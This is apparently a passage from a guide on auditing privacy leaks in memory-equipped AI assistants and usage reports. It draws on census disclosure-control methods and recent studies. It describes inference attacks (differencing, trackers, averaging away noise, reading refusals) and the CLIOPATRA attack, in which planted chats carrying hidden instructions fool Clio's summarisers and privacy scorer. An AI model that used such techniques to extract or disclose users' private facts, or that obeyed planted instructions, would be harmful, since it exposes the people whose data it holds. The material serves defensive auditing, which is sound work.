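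Each user's dog needs its own random name because language models produce some names more often than others. If Hobart calls one invented dog in 20 Luna, and every test user has a dog called Luna, guessing alone would produce about 50 correct answers out of 1,000. The planted fact also needs many possible values. If it were the dog's sex, guessing would be right about 500 times out of 1,000, with ordinary variation of about 16 either way. A 1.1% leak would add only five or six correct answers, too few to distinguish from that variation.

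### Leaks that never appear in words

A secret can also leak without any answer mentioning it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, argue that judges who check only what an answer says miss part of the leakage, because a secret in the model's context can also affect the answer's length, formatting and choice of words.

They measure this with a game about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a user has a certain health condition. A referee selects a context in which the fact is either true or false and keeps it hidden. The intruder sends k ordinary requests, p₁ to p_k, receives the answers r₁ to r_k, and guesses. Before playing, the intruder may study the same model with invented users, whose facts the intruder knows. This gives an estimate of how likely each answer is if the fact is true and if it is false. The best guess is the value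 b, true or false, that maximises

P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b)

In other words, the intruder picks whichever version of the fact makes the observed answers more likely.

Fairoze and colleagues played this game with 15 facts about invented users from the CIMemories benchmark, including health conditions and financial events. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, which handled routine tasks for these users. The intruder was a small language model trained on examples of Claude's answers. For comparison, an ordinary language-model judge looked for each fact in the text. The score, called the advantage, is the share of true cases the intruder detects minus the share of false cases it calls true, so random guessing scores zero.

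The ordinary judge detected 8.2% of the true cases and raised false alarms in 2.4% of the false ones, for an advantage (the difference between the two rates) of 0.058. The trained intruder's advantage was 0.319, more than five times as high. It detected 63.8% of the true cases, but its advantage implies false alarms in about 32% of the false ones. When limited to the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the true cases, 1.7 times as many as the judge.

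Suppose 5% of users have a certain illness, so that guessing at random would be right 5% of the time. Of the users the trained intruder said were ill, 23% would actually be ill at its more cautious setting, compared with 15% for the ordinary judge. At its less cautious setting, the intruder's figure would be below 10%. This is a poor way to expose a particular person, though an insurer might still find it useful for sorting thousands of applicants. For an auditor, the result mainly shows that answers can leak information even when reading them turns up nothing.

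The leakage was much stronger for numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request. But trained programs recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to harmless requests, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6's answers. These are the best results from many combinations of requests and programs, so a typical attempt would do worse. The attacker also has to know the number's length. Two of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four digits or more.

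The researchers suggest that the models leak the secret by avoiding it too consistently. If a model mentions many other numbers but consistently avoids 47, the gap suggests that 47 is the secret. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret most also leaked the most. The wording of the instruction to protect the number also made a large difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a single terse line, the attack recovered about 5% of the digits, no better than the 10% expected from guessing. When it was given a long, detailed confidentiality policy, the attack recovered 64%.

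An auditor can look for such leaks by extending the comparison between test accounts that contain a planted fact and control accounts that don't. The auditor trains a program to tell the two groups' answers apart and tries it on accounts it has not seen, rather than choosing in advance what to count, such as missing soft cheese. For a baseline, the auditor repeats the process with the test and control labels randomly shuffled among the accounts. The test makes most sense for messages an agent sends to outsiders, which a private fact should usually not affect. It is also worth repeating whenever a company rewrites its confidentiality instructions, since a stricter policy can increase leakage without changing anything a reader of the answers would notice.

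## Finding leaks that build up over many answers

Most of the tests described so far score an assistant's answers one at a time. An intruder can combine earlier answers with later ones, so an auditor also has to check what a series of answers reveals. Statistical offices met this problem first in printed tables, and then in computer systems that answered researchers' queries.

### Subtracting one total from another

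Differencing works even when an office has deliberately made its figures less detailed. Dwork (2026) gives an example in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other computer scientists to protest a US order against adding noise to official statistics. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. A count of brewery workers in North Bend would reveal how many people a single firm employs, so the office merges the two industries and publishes one total per town for all beer-related businesses.

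Let those totals be 52 for North Bend and 45 for South Bend. Two of the four firms are publicly owned, and suppose their staff numbers are already public: 40 at the North Bend brewery and 15 at the South Bend bottler. Anyone can then calculate

52 − 40 = 12 and 45 − 15 = 30

which are the staff numbers of the other two firms. The office published neither figure.

In Dwork's example the office also publishes county totals for each industry, which makes things worse. The full table, which only the office sees, looks like this:

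| | Brewing | Bottling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| South Bend | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| County | 70 | 27 | 97 |

If the office published this table and withheld only the 12, a reader could recover it by subtracting along the row or down the column. So the office has to withhold another figure in that row and another in that column. If it withholds the 40 and the 15 but prints the 30, a reader can still work out the other three by subtraction, so it has to withhold the 30 too. Statisticians call withholding these extra figures secondary suppression. With all four withheld, a reader can tell from the totals only that the North Bend bottler has between 0 and 27 workers. But a reader who knows any one of the four can work out the rest, so the protection depends on what readers already know, which the office can only guess.

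*Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* explains that a database that answers only from its non-sensitive data can still reveal the sensitive data, because the two depend on each other. A user who deletes the memory "has diabetes" may leave behind notes about an insulin delivery and a standing appointment with an endocrinologist. An auditor testing deletion should check both whether the assistant repeats the fact and whether someone could still work it out.

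### Questions that get round a rule

An intruder can get around a query system's refusal to count very small groups. A system with records on 1,000 people might refuse any count below 10, and any above 990, since subtracting a very large count from the total gives the count for the few people left out. In 1979, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning and colleagues showed how to defeat such rules with a tracker, a large group that the intruder uses to pad out a small one.

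Say the database covers 480 men and 520 women, and only one of the women is a vet. An intruder who wants to know whether she has diabetes asks how many people are men or diabetic female vets, and gets 481. The number who are women or diabetic female vets is 520. Together the two questions count everybody once and any diabetic female vet twice, so

481 + 520 − 1,000 = 1

and the vet has diabetes. Each question covered at least 480 people, so the rule on small groups never applied.

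An instruction not to state some fact is a chat assistant's equivalent of a minimum group size. An agent that must not give out a home address may still tell a buyer which bus stop is nearest, whether the street has free parking and whether the buyer will pass the school. Each answer can narrow down the address, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

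Random errors in the answers don't necessarily protect the data. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a system that gives too many answers too accurately reveals most of its database. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the proof. Suppose 100 people each have a secret yes or no, and an intruder knows enough about them to ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes. Each answer may be wrong by up to 5. The intruder asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of 100 yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within 5.

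That list can be wrong about at most 20 people. If it had a false no for 11 people, the true count for that group would be 11 and the system's answer would be at least 6, but the count from the list would be 0, which is too far from the system's answer to fit. The list therefore has at most 10 false noes and, by the same reasoning, at most 10 false yeses.

Asking about every possible group among 100 people would take 2^100 questions, too many to ask in practice. Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient version of the attack that needs only about as many randomly chosen questions as there are people, provided the errors are well below the square root of that number. For 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100. Larger errors stop this attack but don't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a random half of its records. Nobody can rebuild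 the whole database from its answers, but they could reveal everything about the half it uses. The US Census Bureau followed the same logic when it rebuilt its 2010 records, using published tables instead of queries.

The theorem applies directly to counts of an assistant's users. If Hobart's company gave employers a dashboard showing how many of their staff had asked about stress, with filters for team, age and start date, a manager could combine the counts in this way. A fixed quarterly report would give the manager far fewer counts to combine. The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary conversation, because a reply about one user isn't a count with a known error. An auditor can still expect that enough accurate replies will expose a user, but has no formula for calculating how many.

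### When a refusal gives the answer away

A more careful system checks each new question against its past answers and refuses if the combination would expose somebody. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014) showed that the refusal itself can expose them. Suppose a system has revealed that three employees earn 150,000 in total, and someone asks for the highest of the three salaries. The highest must be at least 50,000 for the salaries to add up to 150,000. If it were above 50,000, the answer would not show who earned it, and the system would have no reason to refuse. So if the system refuses, all three employees must earn exactly 50,000.

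A system can keep its refusals from leaking information by deciding on them without looking at the confidential data. It considers only the earlier questions and answers, which the person asking already has, and refuses a new question if any answer consistent with them would expose someone. In the salary example, it would refuse to give the highest salary no matter what the three people earned. The intruder could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. However, the system also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

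An assistant's refusal gives away a memory when the assistant refuses more often with the memory than without it. Imagine that 5% of Hobart's users have a note about a mental illness. A recruiter asks each applicant's agent whether the applicant copes well under pressure. The agent declines for 90% of the users with a note and for 2% of the others. Among the applicants whose agents decline, the share with a note is

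(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 70%

so a polite refusal has raised the recruiter's estimate from 5% to 70%. "I can't share the user's health information" is worse than "you would have to ask the applicant", but even the second phrase leaks if the agent uses it mainly for people who have something to hide.

The statisticians' remedy works well here too. Hobart should decide whether to answer based on the question and the recipient, before it reads the memory, so that it declines all recruiters' questions about any applicant's health. An auditor can test this by asking the same questions of accounts with and without a planted illness and comparing how often the agent declines. The comparison should also count silence, changes of subject and unusually vague replies, because a recruiter can draw the same conclusion from them as from a refusal.

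### Averaging away the noise

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) runs TableBuilder, an online tool that lets people make their own tables from census data. It adds a small random error to each count and returns zero for very small counts. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) showed how to remove the random error.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If each answer has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, the average of n independent answers has a typical error of

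σ / √n

and with 100 answers the error shrinks tenfold, because √100 = 10. If the system adds −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, σ is about 1.41. The average of 100 answers is then typically off by only 0.14, and rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the true count more than 99.9% of the time.

TableBuilder's designers guarded against simple repetition by adding the same error whenever two questions cover exactly the same people, so repeating a question gives the same wrong number every time. Asghar and Kaafar avoided this protection by asking different questions whose answers must add up to the same total. For example, a suburb's population equals its residents in their twenties plus everyone else, and also its residents in their thirties plus everyone else. Each group is a new set of people, so it gets a new error. Twelve age groups can be split in two in 2,047 ways, so an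 attacker can average 2,047 such sums to reduce the error.

To find a small count that the tool had replaced with zero, they combined averaging with differencing. They recovered the exact size of a large group with and without the target category, then subtracted one from the other. For ethical reasons, they ran the attack on invented records behind a test version of the algorithm, which added errors of up to 2. Using 400 queries for each count, they recovered all 107 counts correctly, including six that the system had hidden because they were too small. On an extract from the 1994 US census with errors of up to 5, they recovered about 93% of the counts by age using 500 queries for each count.

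Asghar and Kaafar concluded that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries. For 100 queries, it would have to be ten times as large as for one, which would spoil many small counts. They doubted that limiting queries would work, because 100 queries were enough to remove errors of up to 2 from most counts. They also doubted that checking users' logs would reveal attacks, since an attacker can mix the attack queries with ordinary ones, and each attack query looks like normal research.

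In a public statement in March, ABS (2019) called the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist" and said nobody could reconstruct the entire census through TableBuilder, because the tool doesn't contain all of it. This objection doesn't answer the paper's main finding that an attacker could recover true counts from the data the tool does contain. The agency also pointed to registration and close monitoring of usage. In a letter published the following month, ABS (2019) wrote that it had taken measures against the "theoretical vulnerability" and had not told the researchers about all its protections. It had told Asghar and Kaafar privately that it planned to limit each user's queries, give guests less detailed data and check usage logs. The researchers welcomed tighter control of access but considered query limits and log checks hard to get right. Without an outside test, there is no way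 to know how well the measures work.

An assistant that adds a new random error to a fact each time it answers has the original weakness. If Hobart does this with a user's income, anyone who presses "regenerate" often enough can average the errors away. Choosing one error per fact and reusing it however someone phrases the question would prevent this. An auditor should still try indirect questions, such as what rent or loan the user could afford, because the software may treat each answer as a new fact and give it a new error, much as TableBuilder did with each new group.

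### More tasks, more leaks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025), a benchmark from Meta's research laboratory, measures how an assistant's leaks add up over everyday tasks. It uses ten invented people with an average of 147 remembered facts each. Models write messages on each person's behalf for about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or describing symptoms to an emergency room. GPT-5 judged whether each fact belonged in the message for each task while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. The benchmark scores only the pairs of fact and task on which all three agreed.

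The main measure counts a fact as leaked if the model reveals it in even one message where it does not belong, so every extra attempt adds to the chance of a leak, as with the repeated answers in PersistBench. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. Running each task five times raised the figure to 25.1%. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking independently in each run, five runs would have leaked about 40%. The actual figure is lower, probably because some facts are much more likely to leak than others and do so repeatedly. The additional runs still more than doubled the total, so an auditor who tests each message once will miss many of the facts a model can reveal.

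Over five runs, the eight models leaked between 15% (GPT-4o) and 69% (Qwen-3 32B) of the facts. As in PersistBench, the model that leaked least was also the least useful. GPT-4o included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. The models usually chose the right subject but included too much detail about it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. More surprisingly, one message disclosed to a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and another disclosed a withheld bonus to an emergency room. Telling GPT-5 to include less made it leak less but also include fewer useful facts.

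The 25.1% adds up leaks to many recipients, so it overstates what any one of them knows. The landlord who learns about the nursing licence doesn't also learn what the emergency room was told, unless somebody combines the messages. The total is still a fair measure of how much of a person's information has leaked to at least one recipient. It also misses some leaks, because the judge counted a fact only if the message stated it completely and explicitly.

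### Facts that join across sessions

In *CIMemories*, each sensitive fact is already in memory as a sentence. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant would reveal something its user had never said. Its benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases, each spread over four or five sessions. In a typical case, the user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single session links the user to counselling, but together they give the service, the place and the date.

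The assistant then gets an everyday task that doesn't require this information, such as writing a packing list for the appointment. Yang and colleagues checked each case with three language models, which all had to agree that no single session gave away the secret. They tested six memory systems, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the answers and instructing it not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. Each system tried every case three times, and a case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the whole secret.

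| What the model could see | Cases disclosed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 0% |
| Memories from LangMem, the lowest of the six systems | 5.9% |
| Memories from A-Mem, the highest of the six | 13.9% |
| All earlier sessions in full | 22.9% |

All six systems disclosed secrets, and did so with each of the other models Yang and colleagues tried. The differences between systems mean less than they seem to. LangMem passed all three parts of the secret to the model in only 60% of attempts, compared with 100% for A-Mem. When all three parts reached the model, the two systems' answers disclosed the secret at almost the same rate, about 14%. LangMem's better score came mostly from losing information, so a later version with a better memory could easily do worse.

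Memory can also make a secret easier to find than it was in the original conversations. In 15 of the 40 cases where A-Mem disclosed a secret, the model had kept it when reading the full sessions. Yang and colleagues then replaced the shared names and code prefixes that linked records, but left the service, place and date readable. In the 207 cases where all three remained visible, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for another system, MemGPT. A census office would recognise this as linkage, because the shared code connects records as age and postcode do in census data. An auditor who searches an assistant's memory only for sensitive words will therefore miss part of the risk.

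Other remedies had drawbacks. Masking personal details ended the disclosures for these two systems, but it cut the share of tasks completed from 20% to 5% for A-Mem and from 18% to 7% for MemGPT. A stricter privacy instruction halved MemGPT's disclosures but barely changed A-Mem's. Using a second model to check each answer before it went out stopped nearly all disclosures, but that model was given information about what each task permitted, which a real product would have to work out.

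The researchers invented these cases to contain a secret, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users are exposed. The model also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks in each of these set-ups, and language models did all the scoring. The result that matters for an audit is that facts which pass inspection separately can combine later, in a session nobody foresaw when the assistant stored them.

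### Memory that draws out more

An assistant's answers also affect what its user says next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from a real but anonymous respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. A language model played each user in 80 sessions with an assistant. The assistant kept the same kind of notes in both versions of the experiment, but could read its notes from earlier sessions in only one. Every five sessions, a model tried to infer all 24 attributes from the notes.

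By the later sessions, the notes for all four models tested revealed more about users whose assistant could read the notes, and the gap generally widened with time. The two groups gave away an attribute about equally often in their first messages (21.2% and 20.5%). After the assistant had replied, users gave away an attribute in 18.5% of messages if the assistant had memory and 12.1% if it didn't.

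The researchers traced this to a loop. A user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant notes it. Some sessions later, the assistant assumes in a reply that the user works shifts, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which the assistant also notes. More than a third of the replies from assistants with memory brought up something from an earlier session in this way. When the researchers removed all such mentions of some attributes for ten sessions, users' first clear disclosures of those attributes fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000. That drop was 2.3 times what they would expect if each mention affected only the user's next message, so each turn of the loop seems to make the next one more likely.

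Users could not easily avoid this. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and leaving the guess uncorrected lets the assistant record it as true. Declining to discuss the subject also leaked information, for the reason Kenthapadi and colleagues identified in databases. In a version where users avoided stating their attributes, uninsured users declined to talk about health insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured users. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess "not insured", which made it right more often about uninsured users and wrong more often about insured ones.

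The most effective remedy was a short instruction to the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. This reduced what the notes revealed to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in answer quality. In a pilot with eight real people, the assistant inferred more new attributes about each of them when its memory was on. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and simulated users may agree with an assistant more readily than people do.

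The length of the experiment can change an auditor's conclusion. With one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, memory reduced what the notes revealed for up to about the first half of the run, because conversations were shorter when users had less to explain. An auditor who stopped after 20 sessions could have concluded that memory protects privacy. The loop also can't appear in a test that plants facts from a fixed script, because a script doesn't react to what the assistant says. At least some of the test users need to be people, or models playing people, who do react.

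### Auditing a sequence of answers

To test for leaks that build up, an auditor writes a sequence of questions for each intruder in the inventory and scores what the intruder knows after every answer. Suppose Hobart's agent must not reveal an applicant's income, and a landlord knows only that it is between £20,000 and £100,000. The landlord asks whether the applicant could afford various flats, where a flat is affordable if the rent is no more than 30% of income.

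| Rent the landlord asks about | Agent's answer | Incomes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| £1,500 a month | Yes | £60,000 to £100,000 |
| £2,000 a month | No | £60,000 to £80,000 |
| £1,750 a month | No | £60,000 to £70,000 |
| £1,625 a month | Yes | £65,000 to £70,000 |

No reply contains an income, so a scorer who read them separately would pass all four. The last column combines the replies so far and shows the range shrinking from £80,000 to £5,000. If the company decided that a landlord should never be able to narrow an income to a range smaller than £10,000, the agent would have to stop before answering the fourth question. It should stop there whatever the true income is, because a refusal that depended on the answer would reveal the answer.

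The auditor should keep a running total for each person whose data is at risk, not for each account asking questions, because a landlord can open a second account and a couple selling a flat can share the answers they get. Each test user needs two figures: what the best-informed single recipient could work out, and what all the recipients could work out together. The first shows the likely harm from one landlord or buyer. The second is the better guide if the recipients work for the same company or if someone steals their messages.

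For tables, an office can in principle calculate how much its published figures reveal together, because each figure is an equation in a known set of variables. But Asghar and Kaafar point out that finding every harmful combination of queries can take an infeasible amount of computing. Offices that add carefully measured noise can instead count each answer against a privacy budget, because they know how much each answer can reveal.

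A log of conversations provides neither the equations nor the known amounts. The unknowns include anything the user has ever mentioned, and a reply about cheese may hint at a pregnancy even though the log has no column for pregnancy. How much a reply reveals also depends on what the reader has learned elsewhere. The most practical substitute is to give the whole log to a capable language model at regular intervals, have it guess the planted facts, and compare its success with the guessing baseline. The result is an estimate for that model only, and a better model may guess more accurately. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, stronger models inferred more from the same notes, so an auditor should rescore old logs when new models come out, even if the assistant has added nothing to them.

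To run the same check on real users, the company would have to keep a single log of everything its assistant had told anyone about each of them. That log would be at least as sensitive as the memories it was meant to protect and would need its own row in the inventory.

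## Choosing between less detail, withholding and added noise

When an audit finds that a published table exposes someone, a statistical office can publish less detail, withhold figures or change them slightly. A company that publishes reports on how people use its assistant has the same choices. Suppose a draft of Hobart's quarterly usage report shows that one vet in a small town asked about addiction. The town has only one vet, so a colleague who read the report would learn that she had asked about it.

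### Five protections for a table

| Protection | What happens to the vet's entry | Cost in accuracy | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | The report counts health workers in the county, not vets in the town | The figures are true but give no information about the town or about vets | Subtracting overlapping groups, or combinations that stay unique after grouping |
| Suppression | The report leaves the entry blank, along with others that would reveal it by subtraction | Gaps, mostly for small places and minorities | Subtraction, or outside knowledge of another blank entry |
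| Record swapping | Before counting, staff exchange the vet's town with that of a similar user elsewhere | Local details are wrong by an amount readers can't see | Rebuilding records from many tables, because most records never moved |
| Synthetic data | A model fitted to the real records generates artificial ones, and the report counts those | Patterns that the model missed disappear or change | Testing whether the model has copied real records |
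| Noise | Software adds a random number, so the 1 may appear as 0 or 3 | Small counts become unreliable, while large ones barely change | Averaging many answers that have independent errors |

Publishing less detail (coarsening) and withholding figures (suppression) are popular because every figure that remains is true, but subtracting one published figure from another can undo both. Offices that use suppression set a minimum count for publication, and Desfontaines gives five as an example in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. Lin and Slavković cite research that found serious weaknesses in suppression, even when offices also withhold the figures that would allow subtraction.

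Swapping and synthetic data keep the tables complete. Synthetic data can suit a researcher who wants to practise an analysis before applying for access to the real records. Drawing conclusions from it is risky, because a model that reproduces ages and incomes correctly may still get the relationship between them wrong. A model that matches the real data more closely is also more likely to copy someone's record.

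Statistical offices often combine methods. For the person-level files from its 2010 census, the US Census Bureau released only a tenth of the records, capped extreme values, altered some ages in large households and replaced some answers with synthetic ones. Abowd and colleagues point out that the bureau protected its block tables only by swapping and aggregation. It later reconstructed records from those tables.

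### What differential privacy promises

Adding noise raises the question of how much is enough. Differential privacy answers it by limiting how much any one record can change the probability of any result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, state the condition as

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the procedure that produces the release, x and x′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The term δ allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit and is zero in the examples that follow.

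One person can change a count by at most 1. An office can therefore meet the condition by adding a random whole number k, drawn from what statisticians call the discrete Laplace distribution:

Pr(k) = (1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|k|)

At ε = 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time, +1 and −1 17% of the time each, and +2 and −2 about 6% of the time each. It exceeds 2 in either direction only 7% of the time.

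Suppose the number of people in the town who asked Hobart about addiction is 7 if the vet is one of them and 6 if she isn't. Her colleague knows about the other six and thinks the chance that she asked is 50%. The report prints 8. The noise was +1 if she asked, which has a probability of 17.0%, and +2 if she didn't, which has a probability of 6.3%. The first is e, or 2.72, times as likely as the second, so the colleague's new estimate is

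2.72 / (2.72 + 1) ≈ 73%

For a reader who starts at even odds, any printed number of 7 or more leads to 73%, and any number of 6 or less leads to 27%. That reader can't get above 73% from this count, whatever else they know. A reader who starts at 5% can reach at most 12.5%, whereas suppression sets no comparable limit.

The promise covers only what the vet's own record adds, not what her colleague could infer from figures about vets in general.

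Repeated releases weaken the protection. Under the simplest accounting, their epsilons add up, so 52 weekly counts at ε = 1 have a total ε of 52. The limit on the change in the reader's odds is then e^52, or about 4 followed by 22 zeros, which is too high to offer any real protection. If the vet is in all 52 counts or none, and the other six people are in every one, her colleague can tell which by checking whether most of the printed numbers are 7 or more, and would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

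To keep the year's total ε at 1, Hobart's company could use an ε of 1/52 each week, but the typical error would rise from 1.4 to about 74. An error of that size makes a count of 7 useless, though it changes a count of 7,000 by only about 1%. Publishing four times a year instead, with an ε of 0.25 each time, would bring the typical error below 6. When there are many releases with a small ε each, more refined accounting can give a lower total ε in return for a small δ.

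Adding rows to a table doesn't necessarily use more of this budget. If each user appears in only one row, ε = 1 covers the whole table. If a user can appear in five rows because they asked about five topics, the noise in each row has to be about five times as large.

### The 2020 US census

After reconstructing individual records from its published 2010 tables, the Census Bureau compared suppression, heavier swapping and differential privacy for 2020. Abowd and colleagues conclude that the other two methods either failed to stop this kind of attack or damaged the figures too much for drawing voting districts. Desfontaines stresses that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful among the methods that stopped the attack, not because its mathematics was elegant.

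*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that the main program, the TopDown Algorithm, adds noise to counts at every level from the nation to the block, using a bell-shaped distribution instead of the Laplace. After this, a state's county counts no longer add up to the state's count, and some counts fall below zero. The program therefore starts with the nation and finds non-negative whole numbers close to the noisy counts. It then does the same for each lower level, making the parts add up to the level above. State populations stay exact because they determine seats in Congress. The program produces an artificial file of person records, which the Bureau's ordinary software uses to make the tables.

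In June 2021 the Bureau set ε for the redistricting data at 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, or 19.61 in total. Later tables from the same census added to this. These values are so large that the formal guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the guarantee allows an intruder who gave some fact about a person a one-in-a-million chance of being true to become more than 96% sure of it.

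The system's defenders reply that no real intruder gets near that limit. The Bureau divides the total among many counts and geographic levels, so each block-level count still carries substantial noise. To reach the full 17.14, an intruder would have to combine all the counts perfectly and already know nearly everything about everyone else. The defenders also cite the Bureau's own test, in which the attack on people who stand out did little better than guessing against the 2020 noise.

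That is good evidence against the attack the Bureau tried, but an office that relies on it is trusting a test, much as it did with swapping, and a better attack might reveal more. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of redistricting effects, calls the system's overall guarantees "poorly understood". Even at a large ε, differential privacy still lets the Bureau publish exactly how the system works without weakening it, whereas the Bureau kept its swapping rates secret.

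Many data users were unhappy with the results. Some blocks appeared to contain children but no adults, because separate counts received separate noise. Making the numbers consistent also introduced bias. Suppose a program adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to the count for a group that has no members in a block, and replaces any negative result with zero. The published count will average 0.43. Over 1,000 such entries, the program adds about 425 people who don't exist, and if the total has to stay fixed, it must subtract them from groups that do have members. The Bureau's program is more sophisticated, but it is subject to the same bias, which tends to make small groups look larger and more scattered than they are.

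Some of the anger was about errors becoming visible. The Bureau has added noise of some kind to census data since 1990, but swapping gave users no way to calculate its effect, so most treated the figures as exact. Lin and Slavković argue that analysts should include privacy noise in their margins of error, as they do with sampling error. They can do this when an office publishes the amount of noise, although later adjustments complicate the calculation. Desfontaines adds that some users objected because they could no longer rebuild individual records from the tables, a practice demographers had admitted was common. A committee of Bureau executives was due to choose the method for 2030, but a US order of June 2026 then ruled out noise.

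### How Clio summarises conversations

A usage report is harder to protect than a census table if it describes conversations in words. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for such reports, since renamed Anthropic Insights, which works on a random sample of chats. A small Claude model reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to omit private details. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones into clusters, and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again leaving out private details. Another model scores the descriptions for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that reveal too much.

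Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations. The scoring model rated about 10% of the raw chats as 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no cluster description scored below 4. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers, but staff and models had inserted the privacy violations in those examples on purpose. The test shows that ordinary chats rarely leak through Clio by accident, but it did not include deliberate attempts to make them leak.

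Anthropic then began sharing Clio's output with outsiders. In 2026 it ran studies for groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic published the resulting clusters. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. Anthropic therefore plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

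### Minimum group sizes and planted chats

Companies' minimum group sizes are larger than the five that a statistical office might use for a table, but the numbers are not directly comparable. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT published only results that covered at least 100 users. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for one of its economic reports gives minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region. A hundred conversations could come from a handful of heavy users, while a census count of five means five people. A written description of 50 chats can also include a detail from just one of them, whereas a count gives only a number.

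As in official tables, readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the ones that are shown. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with 70% rated "low" for frustration and 29% "medium". The system hides the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation, rated "high". Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That is reasonable for frustration, but a statistical office would normally withhold a second figure or merge two categories, because the next table might cover something more sensitive, such as illnesses.

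The protection from a minimum group size also depends on the other members being real and independent. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested what happens when they aren't. They built a local copy of Clio with a minimum of 50 chats per cluster and ran it on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The intruder knew a target's age, sex and some symptoms, and wanted to learn the disease. To do this, the intruder planted 49 chats that resembled the target's and carried hidden instructions for the summarising models. If the target's chat joined them, the cluster reached 50 and Clio described it, even though the target's chat was the only one the intruder hadn't planted.

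With Claude models and one known symptom, this intruder named the right disease for 34% of targets, compared with 22% for a language model that guessed from the same facts without seeing any clusters. The intruder guessed when no useful cluster appeared, so many of its correct answers were guesses. A version that answered only when a cluster named a disease gave answers for 17% of targets, and all of them were right.

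The attack worked less well as the number of other chats grew. The next figures are for Claude models, with five known symptoms and an intruder who never guesses.

| Chats analysed | Targets whose disease the intruder extracted | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 100% |

The scoring model, Clio's final safeguard, caught none of these leaks. Across the four families of models that Annamalai and colleagues tried, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a target's disease, and more than half of those descriptions got the top privacy score. The scoring model treated age, sex and a common illness as generic facts, which they are individually, but together they described someone the intruder already knew.

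Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It announces the sampling period only after a study, takes a small random sample and has staff read every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn the details in advance, and that the Imperial College audit did not test planted chats.

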